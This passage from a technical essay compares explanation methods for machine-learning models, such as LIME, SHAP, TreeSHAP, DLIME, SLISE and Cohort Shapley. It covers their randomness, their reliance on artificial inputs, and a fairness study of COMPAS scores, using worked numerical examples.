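Here πᵢ is again the weight of the input, so the model's expected errors are smaller close to the applicant. The program starts with a broad assumption about the coefficients, centred on zero, and updates it using the black box's answers. This gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, and the middle 95% of it is a credible interval. BayLIME uses similar mathematics to steady the estimate with prior knowledge, but this method uses it to show how uncertain the estimate is.

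The earlier coefficients were 0.30 for debt and 0.28 for income, each with a standard error of 0.03. The interval for debt would run from about 0.24 to 0.36, and the interval for income from about 0.22 to 0.34. The difference between the coefficients could plausibly be anything from −0.06 to 0.10, so we can't tell from this sample which feature matters more.

Slack and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of additional artificial inputs needed to reach a chosen interval width. Reducing the width from 0.12 to 0.03 takes 16 times as many inputs, or 80,000 instead of 5,000.

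These intervals measure uncertainty for one choice of settings. With enough samples, the interval for debt becomes very narrow around LIME's target quantity, even if the kernel is so wide that this quantity describes the model badly. A reader could mistake the narrow interval for evidence of fidelity. Hwang and colleagues add that the method's evaluation did not address disagreement between rankings.

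Hwang and colleagues' broader proposal is distributional reporting, in which users would run the whole procedure several times, summarise the results with measures that account for rank, and compare the variation with a random reference model. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, such a report would show that the feature with the largest average attribution over five runs came first in only 70.2% of runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, the figure was 96–97%. The extra computation is practical for individual decisions, since one explanation on Give Me Some Credit took about ten seconds and five take less than a minute.

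One reply is that someone who is owed a reason can't easily use a distribution. If the bank tells an applicant that debt was the main reason in 70% of runs, she may think there is a 70% chance that debt caused the refusal, or that the refusal itself was uncertain. She still won't know whether to pay off her debt. There is little evidence on how people in her position would read such a report. The 31 participants in Slack and colleagues' user study had backgrounds in computer science, and Hwang and colleagues leave how to communicate the variation to non-experts for future research.

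This reply is convincing about the letter the applicant receives, but not about the calculation behind it. The bank can run SHAP five times, average the attributions and send her a single list. If each run evaluates every coalition with 100 background records, the average is the same as one run with all 500 records, so it is probably more accurate than any single run. If debt and income are too close to separate, the bank can write that they counted about equally, which she can understand without knowing about sampling. It can keep the individual runs on file for an auditor.

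## Deterministic explanations from artificial inputs

A bank can use artificial inputs and still get one repeatable list of reasons. It can fix the random seed, evaluate every coalition of features, use an algorithm that reads the model's internal structure, or choose the artificial inputs by a rule.

| Method | What it needs | Sampling error | What remains arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Queries | Unchanged, but hidden | The seed |
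| Every coalition | Queries, doubling with each feature | None | The background data |
| Model structure | The model's internals | Usually none | The treatment of absent features, or a reference record |
| Chosen inputs | Queries | Often smaller | The rule for choosing them |

### Fixing the seed

Setting a seed is easy and makes reruns identical, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. A three-player game worked through by hand in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate this. Suppose the players are income, debt and years in the job, and the value of a coalition is the number of percentage points it adds to an applicant's predicted risk.

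| Known features | Points added |
|---|---|
| Income | 7 |
| Debt | 11 |
| Job | 14 |
| Income and debt | 18 |
| Income and job | 21 |
| Debt and job | 23 |
| All three | 25 |

The exact Shapley values, which average over all six orders of arrival, are 11.3 points for the job, 8.3 for debt and 5.3 for income. A program might instead draw only one order at random. With seed 42 it draws debt, income, job. Debt adds 11 points, and income and the job add 7 each, so debt is the main reason. With seed 43 it draws job, income, debt. The job adds 14 points, income 7 and debt 4, so the job is the main reason.

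Two of the six orders wrongly make debt the main reason, so about a third of all seeds give that result. A bank that happened to choose seed 42 would give the wrong reason on every run. No real program would sample with only three features, but the same error can happen with 30 features and a few thousand samples.

Alexandra Stadler, Werner Müller and Radoslav Harman warn in *Green LIME* that LIME's random draws can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against the applicant. If LIME is estimating a coefficient of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.03, about 37% of seeds give the estimate the wrong sign.

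If the program sets the seed only once, at startup, each explanation depends on how many random numbers the program has already used for other applicants. An applicant who was tenth in the queue might have received different reasons if she had been eleventh. Resetting the seed to the same value before each explanation solves this, but then everyone gets the same draws, and an unlucky draw can distort many explanations in the same direction. Basing the seed on the application number avoids both problems.

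### Evaluating every coalition

With fixed background data, a program that evaluates every coalition needs no random seed, but it can require too many queries. In the example above, it would always return 11.3, 8.3 and 5.3.

| Features | Coalitions | Queries with 100 background records | Time at 10,000 queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 25,600 | 2.6 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6,553,600 | 11 minutes |
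| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 107 billion | 124 days |

The assumed speed is close to that in Hwang and colleagues' experiments on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Enumeration is therefore practical for a bank whose model uses eight features, and for one whose model uses 16 if the bank explains only a few decisions a day.

Replacing the 100 background records with a single reference record would cut the computation from 124 days to about 30 hours, but the explanation would then depend entirely on that record. Grouping related features also reduces the computation. Thirty features in eight groups have only 256 coalitions, but each group gets a single attribution. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that grouping can also make attributions more stable.

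Some models need far fewer coalitions. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whichever other features are known, so a single order of arrival gives the exact answer, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*. If features interact only in pairs, any order together with its reverse is enough. For example, if debt and income interact, the interaction counts towards whichever arrives later, which is debt in one order and income in the reverse. The average therefore splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on this kind of paired sampling, proves the pairwise case. With 30 features, an order and its reverse pass through only 60 different coalitions.

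The method is no longer exact if three features interact. Seed 43's order in the earlier example is the reverse of seed 42's, and averaging the two gives the job 10.5 points, debt 7.5 and income 7. The ranking is right but the numbers are wrong, because the three features together add five points fewer than expected from the pairs. A user with only query access generally can't rule out such interactions without checking every coalition. Some models, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine, rule them out by design because each tree depends on at most two features.

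### TreeSHAP

Algorithms that use a model's structure can give exact answers for much larger models. For a linear model, the formula given earlier needs only the model's weights and the background averages. The best-known algorithm of this kind for more complex models is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

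A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits, such as "debt above 10,000", until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Because Shapley values are additive, a program can explain each tree in a random forest or boosted model separately and add up the results.

To find the value of one coalition, the program follows the branch that matches the applicant at every split on a known feature. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. For example, if 30% of the records at a split on debt went to the high-debt branch, that branch gets a weight of 0.3 and the other gets 0.7.

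Repeating this for every coalition would take too long. TreeSHAP instead passes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of coalitions that would reach each leaf. It stores a separate proportion for each coalition size, because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to calculate how much the leaf's value adds to the contribution of each feature on the path. Features that aren't on the path can't affect whether an input reaches the leaf, so TreeSHAP can ignore them there.

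With T trees, at most L leaves per tree, a maximum depth of D and M features, the computing time falls from the order of

$$TL\,2^M \quad\text{to}\quad TLD^2$$

For a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10, this reduces a factor of about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining such a model takes 0.08 seconds.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that TreeSHAP gains its speed by giving up the ability to work on every type of model. It needs the feature and threshold at each split and the value of each leaf, and the version above also needs the number of training records that reached each node. A bank has this information about its own model, but an outside auditor who can only send queries doesn't.

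For classifiers, the trees' outputs usually add up to the log-odds rather than the probability. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used log-odds when they needed exact values for comparison. On this scale, a probability of 0.5 is 0 and a probability of 0.9 is about 2.2. Features can rank differently on the two scales, so the bank should state which scale its explanations use.

### Two treatments of absent features

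Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which weights branches by training records, needs no background data, but its results can depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Filom and colleagues demonstrate this with two trees that give the same output for every input. Both trees output 2.03 if feature 2 is negative. If feature 2 is positive, they output 1 when feature 1 is negative and 2 when feature 1 is positive. One tree splits on feature 2 first, and the other splits on feature 1 first.

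Their example also gives the share of training records in each region, which is enough to calculate the contributions for an input with a negative feature 1 and a positive feature 2.

| Method | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on feature 2 first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on feature 1 first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
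| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The path-dependent results differ because the shares at a lower split come only from the records that reached it, while the shares at the top come from all records. The method is deterministic, since each result is repeatable, but it isn't implementation invariant. The two trees are almost equally good by the usual criteria for choosing a split, so a small change in the training data could determine which one the bank uses, and therefore which reason it gives.

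The interventional version fills in absent features from background records, as Kernel SHAP does, and gives the same answer for both trees. The user still has to choose those records, and the SHAP documentation, as Filom and colleagues cite it, recommends between 100 and 1,000. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of records.

Filom and colleagues found a way to avoid that choice for one type of model. CatBoost, a program for building boosted trees, uses the same split everywhere on a given level of a tree. A tree of depth 6 therefore has 64 leaves and uses at most six features. All inputs that reach the same leaf have the same interventional contributions from that tree, so a program can calculate these once for each leaf and store them in a table. It calculates them from the number of training records in each leaf, which makes the whole training set the background. To explain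 the prediction for an applicant, it only has to look up her leaf in each tree and add the stored values.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, object to artificial inputs because some describe people who couldn't exist, and they list TreeSHAP as a method that uses only real observations. That fairly describes the path-dependent version, which combines leaf values using counts of real records. But the interventional version effectively averages over hybrids of the applicant and the background records, although it uses the tree's structure to avoid querying them one by one.

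### Gradients

For neural networks, the gradient is a deterministic explanation that takes little computation. It measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly, and standard software can calculate it for all features in one pass through the network. The gradient doesn't work for tree ensembles. Their output is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

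A gradient can also be too local. Stadler and colleagues point out that it is the most accurate linear description of the model at the input itself but may not represent the surrounding area. Suppose predicted risk generally rises with debt but has small ripples. If the applicant's debt falls on the downward side of a ripple, the gradient implies that more debt would reduce her predicted risk, which is true for a few more dollars but not for a thousand.

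Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference record b to the input x:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

At α = 0.5, for instance, the program calculates the gradient for an imaginary applicant halfway between the reference record and the real one. The method is deterministic if the program uses a fixed set of steps along the line. GradientSHAP, a related method, draws both the reference record and the position on the line at random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this makes it a sampling-based estimator. Integrated gradients avoid that variation by fixing the reference record, but the choice of record affects every contribution.

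### Choosing LIME's inputs by experimental design

A user who has only query access and too many features for enumeration can still choose the artificial inputs systematically. Green LIME does this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing the most informative measurements when their number is limited. The method is mainly intended to save queries, and therefore energy.

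The method works on numerical features without dividing them into bins. It looks for a D-optimal design, a set of points, each with a share of the sample, that minimizes the joint uncertainty about the surrogate's coefficients. In the one-feature example, the program starts with 201 evenly spaced points with equal shares. It gradually adjusts the shares until a mathematical test shows that the design is close to optimal, then keeps only the points with a share above 1%. This normally leaves two points, one on each side of the input. The search doesn't query the model, because the design depends on the kernel and the permitted range rather than on the model's outputs.

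Querying the same two points repeatedly would add no information, since the model would return the same outputs each time. The program therefore creates the rest of the sample by adding small random noise to the design points. In an illustration with two features and 500 artificial inputs, it used four design points and the original input, and generated the other 495 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the standardised scale.

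Because of this noise, Green LIME is not fully deterministic. Replacing the noise with a fixed pattern of small offsets would make it deterministic, as would using only the design points and the original input. The published results are for the version with noise.

Stadler and colleagues tested Green LIME on a curve with one feature. They explained 11 points on the curve 100 times each, using only ten artificial inputs per explanation. Green LIME's surrogate had a lower average error near the input than LIME's for ten of the 11 points, by between 0.02% and 21%. At the other point, which was at the edge of the range, its error was 35% higher.

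The benefit of Green LIME is clearer in the correlation between the surrogate and the curve. With one feature, this correlation depends only on whether the fitted line slopes in the right direction. At the sixth point, the average correlation was 0.96 for Green LIME and 0.39 for LIME, which implies that LIME's line sloped the wrong way in about 30% of runs.

The kernel at that point was only 0.01 standard deviations wide, so most of LIME's ten inputs must have had almost no weight. Much of the gain may therefore come from placing the inputs closer to it, which GLIME also does by random sampling. A smooth curve with one feature is also much simpler than a bank's model. The same grid for four features would have about 1.6 billion points, so the search would need a different method. The user also still has to choose the kernel width.

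### Spreading Shapley samples evenly

Shapley estimates can also use samples chosen by a fixed rule instead of at random. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as the well-known Sobol sequence, place points so that they cover a space more evenly than random draws do. In one dimension, the Sobol sequence places points at the middle of the interval, then at the quarter marks, then at the eighths. When n points are used to average a smooth function over a few dimensions, the error can fall almost in proportion to 1/n, instead of 1/√n for random sampling.

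A Shapley calculation averages over the orders in which inputs are added, which are discrete rather than continuous. In *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, Goda (2020) considered the related problem of dividing the variance of a model's output among its inputs. He concluded that faster convergence would be hard to achieve because the standard theory requires smooth functions.

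Mitchell and colleagues place Sobol points on the surface of a sphere, turn each point into a list with one number per feature, and sort the list to get an order of the features. With four features, this divides an ordinary sphere into 24 equal regions, one for each possible order.

In tests on boosted-tree models, the Sobol method had larger errors than antithetic sampling, which pairs each random order with its reverse, on four of six datasets. TreeSHAP supplied the exact values for measuring the errors. A method that draws sets of widely separated orders did better than antithetic sampling on all six datasets as the number of samples grew, but those sets are random.

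Evenness improved most with few features, where the improvement is least useful. With 10 features and 1,000 orders, the measure of unevenness was 0.027 for antithetic sampling, 0.018 for Sobol and 0.013 for kernel herding, which repeatedly adds an order unlike those already chosen. But 10 features have only 1,024 coalitions, so evaluating all of them would take less computation than using 1,000 orders and would give an exact result. With 200 features and 100 orders, all the methods scored between 0.083 and 0.086.

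These methods choose orders without regard to the model's outputs. *ShaplEIG* criticises earlier sampling schemes for also failing to adapt to those outputs, and instead chooses coalitions by Bayesian experimental design.

Mitchell and colleagues randomised all their methods, including Sobol, and repeated each test 25 times. A bank could make any of them repeatable by generating one list of feature orders and using it for every applicant. The results would then depend on the column order in the data, because a short list can't treat all features alike. Swapping the debt and income columns could change both contributions. The bank can fix the column order, but it would need a second list to estimate the remaining error.

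## Explainers that use only existing data

A deterministic explainer can base its explanations on people who could not exist. Suppose the bank adds age to its model, and a 22-year-old applies for a loan. For the coalition that contains only her age, Kernel SHAP combines that age with each background applicant's other features. If 20 of the 100 background applicants have spent more than ten years in their current job, 20 of the 100 resulting hybrids would have started that job before the age of 12. Evaluating every coalition with a fixed background makes the explanation repeatable, but the same 20 hybrids contribute to it every time.

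Such inputs are the second reason, after randomness, to restrict an explainer to existing data. In more extreme examples from Mase and colleagues, combining features from different records can describe people who graduated from high school before they were born, or patients whose systolic blood pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) is below their diastolic pressure (the low point between beats). LIME can create similar combinations because, as Amoukou and Brunel note, its usual sampling ignores the dependencies between features. Artificial inputs also make it possible to disguise an unfair model as fair in LIME and SHAP explanations.

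A model returns an output for any combination of numbers, but its output for a combination no real person could have may mean very little. Training fits the model to real records, and nothing corrects its outputs far from them. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with records that all lie along two parallel lines, with empty space between them. Two models can classify every record equally well and still divide the empty space differently. An explainer that samples the empty space can then report that a feature matters more than the real records suggest. Which records get such an explanation depends on which of the two models training happened to produce.

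Björklund and colleagues concede that the explanation in that case is perfectly accurate about the model, but ask how relevant it can be to somebody who will never meet such an input. The answer depends on what the explanation is for. A refused applicant probably wants to know which factors mattered among real loan applicants, whereas an engineer worried about strange inputs needs to see what the model does with them.

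A combination can also be possible even though nobody has recorded it yet, such as a 22-year-old with six years in the job. Mase and colleagues accept that these inputs could be useful but exclude them, because there is no reliable way to tell possible combinations from impossible ones using only a sample of records.

### Fitting a surrogate to a cluster

DLIME keeps LIME's linear surrogate but fits it to a cluster of training records instead of random artificial inputs.

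The program first groups the past applicants by hierarchical clustering, merging the closest clusters until only one is left. It then finds the largest jump in distance from one merge to the next. If the last four merges joined clusters at distances of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 4.0, the largest jump is from 1.4 to 4.0, so the program undoes the final merge and keeps two clusters.

Next, the program finds the past applicant who is closest to the new one across all features, and selects that person's cluster. The method allows several neighbours to vote on the cluster, but Zafar and Khan used only one because adding more made no difference to their results. Finally, the program fits a linear regression to the black box's outputs for the records in the cluster. The coefficients are the explanation, and the user chooses how many features to see.

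None of these steps involves a random draw. To test the result, Zafar and Khan trained a random forest and a neural network on each of three medical datasets. They picked one test patient per dataset at random and ran both explainers ten times. The table gives the average Jaccard distance between the features that different runs selected.

| Dataset | Black box | LIME | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 9.43% | 0 |
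| Breast cancer | Neural network | 57.95% | 0 |
| Liver disease | Random forest | 17.87% | 0 |
| Liver disease | Neural network | 55.00% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Random forest | 16.46% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | Neural network | 39.04% | 0 |

DLIME's zeros confirm that the software behaves as its design implies. LIME's figures are less informative because they come from one patient per dataset, who may not be typical. In the later paper, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability*, Zafar and Khan repeated the comparison for every test record, and DLIME's average distance was again zero in every case.

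The later paper also introduced DLIME-Tree, which replaces the linear regression with a random forest of ten trees. Zafar and Khan disabled the forest's random behaviour, presumably by fixing its seed. If so, DLIME-Tree is repeatable only in the same way as LIME with a fixed seed.

### What DLIME's quality score measured

Zafar and Khan compared the quality of the explanations on six public and six synthetic datasets. DLIME or DLIME-Tree matched or beat LIME and the other variants on all but two. A variant that formed its clusters with K-means was significantly better on one synthetic dataset, and LIME was significantly better on another.

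To measure this "quality", Zafar and Khan trained a separate logistic regression on the same data and treated it as the true model. An explanation scored well if its coefficients had a high cosine similarity to those of the logistic regression. The score did not directly involve the random forest or the neural network, so it did not measure fidelity to the black box.

Suppose the bank's neural network ignores debts below 10,000, while a logistic regression gives every extra dollar of debt the same weight. A correct explanation for an applicant with a debt of 5,000 would show that small changes in her debt have no effect, and it would lose points for that. A two-class logistic regression also uses the same coefficients for everybody. The score therefore favours explanations that change little from person to person, which a regression on a large cluster is likely to produce.

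A second test in the same paper measured how well the selected features predicted the true classes. DLIME-Tree had the highest accuracy. This suggests that the features are related to the disease, but the black box may have used different ones.

In *AL-DLIME*, Holm (2023) compared the explainers with the black box, a random forest, on four datasets on cancer and cardiovascular disease. LIME was the most faithful overall, ahead of both DLIME and Holm's extension of it, AL-DLIME, which adds active learning, in which a program selects the records it learns from. AL-DLIME predicted the diagnosis most accurately of the three explainers, and several times it was more accurate than the random forest. A surrogate can be more accurate than the forest only if it disagrees with the forest about some patients, and those disagreements are faults in an explanation even when they improve the diagnosis.

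Holm's study is a master's thesis that tests only one type of black box, and it doesn't settle which method is better in general, but it does measure the right thing. The twelve-dataset comparison doesn't show that DLIME describes black boxes more accurately than LIME.

### Two clusters, perhaps two explanations

In the original tests, the largest jump always produced two clusters. A thyroid dataset with three classes later produced three. The number of clusters may limit how many different explanations DLIME can give.

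If the regression treats all records in a cluster equally, the new applicant affects the result only by determining which cluster the program uses, so everyone assigned to that cluster gets the same coefficients. With two clusters, the bank would have only two sets of coefficients to explain 10,000 refusals. Each set would describe the model's average behaviour over a large part of the data, so the explanations would not be very local.

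If the regression instead gives more weight to records close to the applicant, as LIME does, then every applicant can have her own coefficients. Published descriptions don't settle which version is correct. Zafar and Khan's text describes an ordinary linear regression on all records in the cluster, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* describes the method similarly. But Zafar and Khan's pseudocode calculates each record's distance from the input and passes these distances to the regression. A user can test which version a program implements by explaining the predictions for two people in the same cluster. Identical coefficients would suggest that the program doesn't use distance weights.

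More clusters would allow more explanations but leave fewer records for each regression. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 complete records, and 64 of them were used for training. Two clusters therefore held an average of 32 patients each, with 20 features per patient. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of records may affect the accuracy of DLIME's explanations.

Another weakness is that DLIME forms its clusters without using the model's outputs. It may group two applicants who are alike in income, job and loan size but have debts of 9,000 and 11,000. If the model treats debts above 10,000 quite differently, a single straight line will describe its predictions poorly for both. In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues make this objection and propose a method that clusters each feature separately, dividing its range into regions where the model's predictions roughly follow a straight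 line. To explain an applicant's prediction, the method fits a linear surrogate to the records that fall in the same region as hers on every feature.

MASALA's clustering is deterministic if it starts from evenly spaced records, as the published algorithm specifies. One passage of the paper describes random starting records instead, so a program based on that passage could vary between runs. MASALA scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency over ten repeated explanations, while LIME scored between 0.54 and 0.94, depending on the dataset and kernel width. On aircraft engine data, MASALA's average error at the input was 35.9, compared with at least 66.9 for LIME. On weather data, MASALA's error was 0.50 degrees. LIME with a very narrow kernel had almost no error on the weather data, but its consistency score was the lowest, at 0.54.

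### Searching for the records that one line fits

DLIME and MASALA first choose a group of records and then fit a linear model to it. SLISE reverses the order by looking for a linear model that passes exactly through the input and matches the black box on as many existing records as possible.

Björklund and colleagues express this as a loss, a number that the program tries to make as small as it can:

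$$\text{Loss}=\sum_{i:\,|r_i|\le\varepsilon}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n}-\varepsilon^2\right)+\text{penalty}$$

Here rᵢ is the difference between the line and the black box for record i, n is the number of records, and ε is the largest difference the user will tolerate. The sum excludes records with a larger difference. The penalty works as it does in LIME.

Each matching record subtracts ε² from the loss and adds r²/n, where r is its remaining error. No matching record's error exceeds the tolerance ε, so together the errors add at most ε². Ignoring the penalty, a line that matches more records is therefore never worse than one that matches fewer, and the size of the errors matters only between lines that match the same number.

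Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for an applicant with a debt of 15,000, and the bank has five other records that differ only in debt. The tolerance is 0.01. For simplicity, the example skips the step where SLISE converts probabilities to log-odds.

| Debt | Black box | SLISE's line | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 13,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 12,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
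| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 9,000 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Both lines pass through the applicant. SLISE's line rises by 0.02 for every 1,000 of debt and matches three records exactly. The least-squares line rises by about 0.049, a compromise between the two groups, and misses every record by more than the tolerance. With SLISE, the applicant would learn that each 1,000 of debt adds 0.02 to her risk, and she could also see the three people whose records fit the same line.

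The loss does not depend on distance. In a larger dataset, some of the matching records might be nothing like the applicant, so "local" here means only that the line passes through her record. A smaller tolerance generally leaves fewer matching records and a more local explanation. Björklund and colleagues chose a tolerance for their experiments that would match about half of the data.

### Why SLISE can still vary between runs

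Finding the best line means finding the largest subset of the records that a single line can match, and 100 records have about 10³⁰ subsets. Björklund and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Even an approximation of guaranteed quality is hard to compute.

SLISE therefore makes the problem easier by first replacing the sharp cut-off at ε with a smooth one. It uses the solution as the starting point for a slightly sharper version, and repeats this until the cut-off is almost exact. The final line may match many records, but fewer than the best possible line would.

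The result can depend on where the search begins. The original algorithm started with all coefficients at zero, while a later version can choose its start from small random subsets of the records. With random starts, two runs may end at different lines, even though both use the same existing data and no artificial inputs. Always starting from zero would remove this source of variation, but every run could still return the worse of the two lines.

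Björklund and colleagues tested this by rerunning the explainers and comparing the order of the coefficients. SLISE was consistent on most datasets but varied on the two containing cars and handwritten digits. The researchers attribute the variation to having too few records for the number of features. Each digit, for example, has 784 features, one per pixel. More records tend to make the search problem smoother.

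### How SLISE compared with LIME and SHAP

Björklund and colleagues compared the three methods on tables, film reviews and images, with 100 runs for each method and dataset. In most tests, LIME and SHAP used 10,000 artificial inputs per explanation.

SLISE and SHAP both matched the black box exactly at the input, while LIME's surrogate sometimes had a larger error there than a single linear model fitted to all the data. SLISE also had the best coverage, the share of records on which the surrogate's output was within 0.1 of the black box's. Its surrogates generally gave the best predictions for the input's nearest neighbour.

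The first two results follow largely from SLISE's design, which forces the line through the input and then maximises the number of matching records. LIME and SHAP aren't designed to match existing records. A more independent test, which needed artificial inputs, altered the features that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the black box's output changed. SLISE did about as well as the others, except on one image dataset, where it was clearly better.

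Part of SLISE's advantage may come from how it fits a line rather than from its use of existing data. Björklund and colleagues also built a hybrid that drew artificial inputs as LIME does but fitted the surrogate with SLISE, and it identified important features better than ordinary LIME. Restricting LIME to existing data and changing its regression are separate improvements, and a study that makes both at once can't show how much each contributes.

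### Particle jets

Of the image datasets, SLISE did best on the one showing jets, the sprays of particles that appear when protons collide at high energy. A neural network classified each jet as coming from a quark or a gluon, two kinds of elementary particle that physicists can't observe directly. Gluon jets usually contain more particles and spread more widely.

Artificial inputs are a serious problem for networks trained on particle jets. A random change to a jet can violate the conservation of energy, and the training data contains no jets that break the laws of physics. In a jet image, the shade of each pixel represents the energy of the particles that passed through it, so when LIME greys out a patch, it adds or changes particles instead of removing information.

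SLISE used only jets already in the dataset. These came from a simulation of proton collisions, so they obey the physical laws built into it. For a jet to which the network assigned an 84% probability of coming from a quark, SLISE's explanation was mainly the jet's narrow shape and high momentum. For a gluon-like jet image, the explanation reflected how widely the energy was spread. Both explanations agree with the theory. SLISE was also the only method that consistently found the pixels that were important to the network's prediction.

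Agreement with physics is encouraging, but it doesn't prove on its own that an explanation is faithful. If the network had learned a flawed shortcut, a faithful explanation would have contradicted the theory. The test with altered pixels is better evidence, although the same objection about impossible jets applies to it.

Björklund and colleagues also used an artificial input to check SLISE's explanation of a handwritten 2, which gave great weight to the horizontal stroke at the bottom. They drew an image containing only a horizontal line in that place, and the network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2. Existing data could suggest that the stroke was important, but showing that it was enough by itself required an artificial image.

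Choosing different records can also change what is being explained. When Björklund and colleagues gave SLISE only images of 2s and 3s, the explanation shifted to the areas where those two digits differ. The bank could similarly compare an applicant only with people who wanted a loan of the same size. Such comparisons are useful, but the bank must report which records it used.

### Averaging over similar people

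Cohort Shapley applies the restriction to Shapley values. It calculates attributions with the same formula as SHAP but changes the value of a coalition. Instead of creating hybrids, it finds the existing records that are similar to the applicant on the features in the coalition, and averages their predictions:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)} f(x_i)$$

The cohort C(S) contains every record that is similar to the applicant on all features in the coalition S. When S is empty, the cohort includes everyone. The cohort shrinks as features are added to S, and a feature is important if adding it changes the cohort's average a lot. The cohort is never empty because it always includes the applicant's own record.

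The user has to define "similar" for each feature. For a yes-or-no feature, it normally means having the same value. For debt, it could mean owing an amount within 1,000 of the applicant's debt or in the same range. Mase and colleagues cite statistical studies in which dividing a variable into more than about five or ten ranges brought little further benefit. They admit that these choices are a burden, but argue that people can at least see and discuss them.

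Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has three yes-or-no features and the formula f = x₁ − 2x₂, which doesn't use x₃. The record to explain is (0,0,0), for which the output is 0. They first use a dataset that contains each of the eight combinations once, and then one that contains only seven, without (1,1,0), because that combination is impossible.

| Known features | Cohort average, eight records | Cohort average, seven records |
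|---|---|---|
| None | −1/2 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

With eight records, adding x₁ lowers the average by 0.5, whichever features are already known. Adding x₂ always raises it by 1, and adding x₃ never changes it. The attributions are therefore −0.5, 1 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 0 and the overall average of −0.5.

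With seven records, x₃ makes a difference when it is the first feature to arrive. The average then rises from −3/7 to −1/3, which is an increase of 2/21. In every other position, x₃ still changes nothing. It comes first in two of the six orders, so its attribution is

$$\phi_3=\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{2}{21}=\frac{2}{63}\approx 0.03$$

The model hasn't changed and still ignores x₃. But x₃ now carries information about the other features, because a record with x₃ = 0 can't have both x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Learning that x₃ is 0 therefore changes the expected prediction. Cohort Shapley measures how knowing a feature's value changes the expected prediction, whether or not the model uses that feature.

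### Credit for features the model ignores

Kernel SHAP, which fills in absent features from the same seven records, would give x₃ a value of exactly zero. The formula for linear models gives −0.43 for x₁ and 0.86 for x₂. These values better describe how this model's output depends on the features. The calculation queries the impossible record (1,1,0), but this is harmless here because the model follows the same simple rule everywhere.

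Mase and colleagues also consider f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃), which equals 1 for (1,1,0) and 0 otherwise. If that combination is impossible, the model returns 0 for every record that can exist. Cohort Shapley gives all three features zero. Kernel SHAP combines the target's x₃ = 0 with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 from another record, which produces an output of 1. It then gives x₃ about 0.05 and the other two features about −0.02 each. These attributions are exact and repeatable, but they come entirely from the impossible combination.

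Different methods suit the two examples, so the choice depends on what the user wants to know. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that giving credit to an unused feature is controversial. They agree that telling a loan applicant to change such a feature would be bad advice, since the change could not affect her result. But giving it credit can be useful in a study of discrimination. A bank that doesn't use race may still use postcodes that reveal it, and a method that gives every unused feature zero credit can't detect this indirect use of race.

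Cohort Shapley needs no random draws if the program evaluates every coalition of features. Each coalition requires only an average of stored predictions, but evaluating all of them becomes impractical with many features, as in other exact Shapley calculations.

### Race and the COMPAS scores

The method needs only a list of people and their predictions, so researchers can apply it to a model they have no access to. In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) used it to study the COMPAS reoffending scores of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS did not use race as an input, and its formula was secret.

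Mase and colleagues counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if their score was in the top six of ten groups. They calculated attributions for five features: prior offences, charge severity, age, race and gender. Five features have only 32 coalitions, so the program could evaluate all of them.

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. The average attribution was +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for White ones, on a scale where 0 means that COMPAS predicted no new offence and 1 means that it predicted one. These attributions show that knowing a defendant's race helps to predict the score, but not that changing it would change the score, since COMPAS never received that information.

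Some of that information is also in the other features. For instance, Black defendants may have more recorded prior offences on average, so race gets part of the credit whenever it is added before the number of offences. Even when race is added last, it can be a proxy for information that COMPAS used but the dataset lacks.

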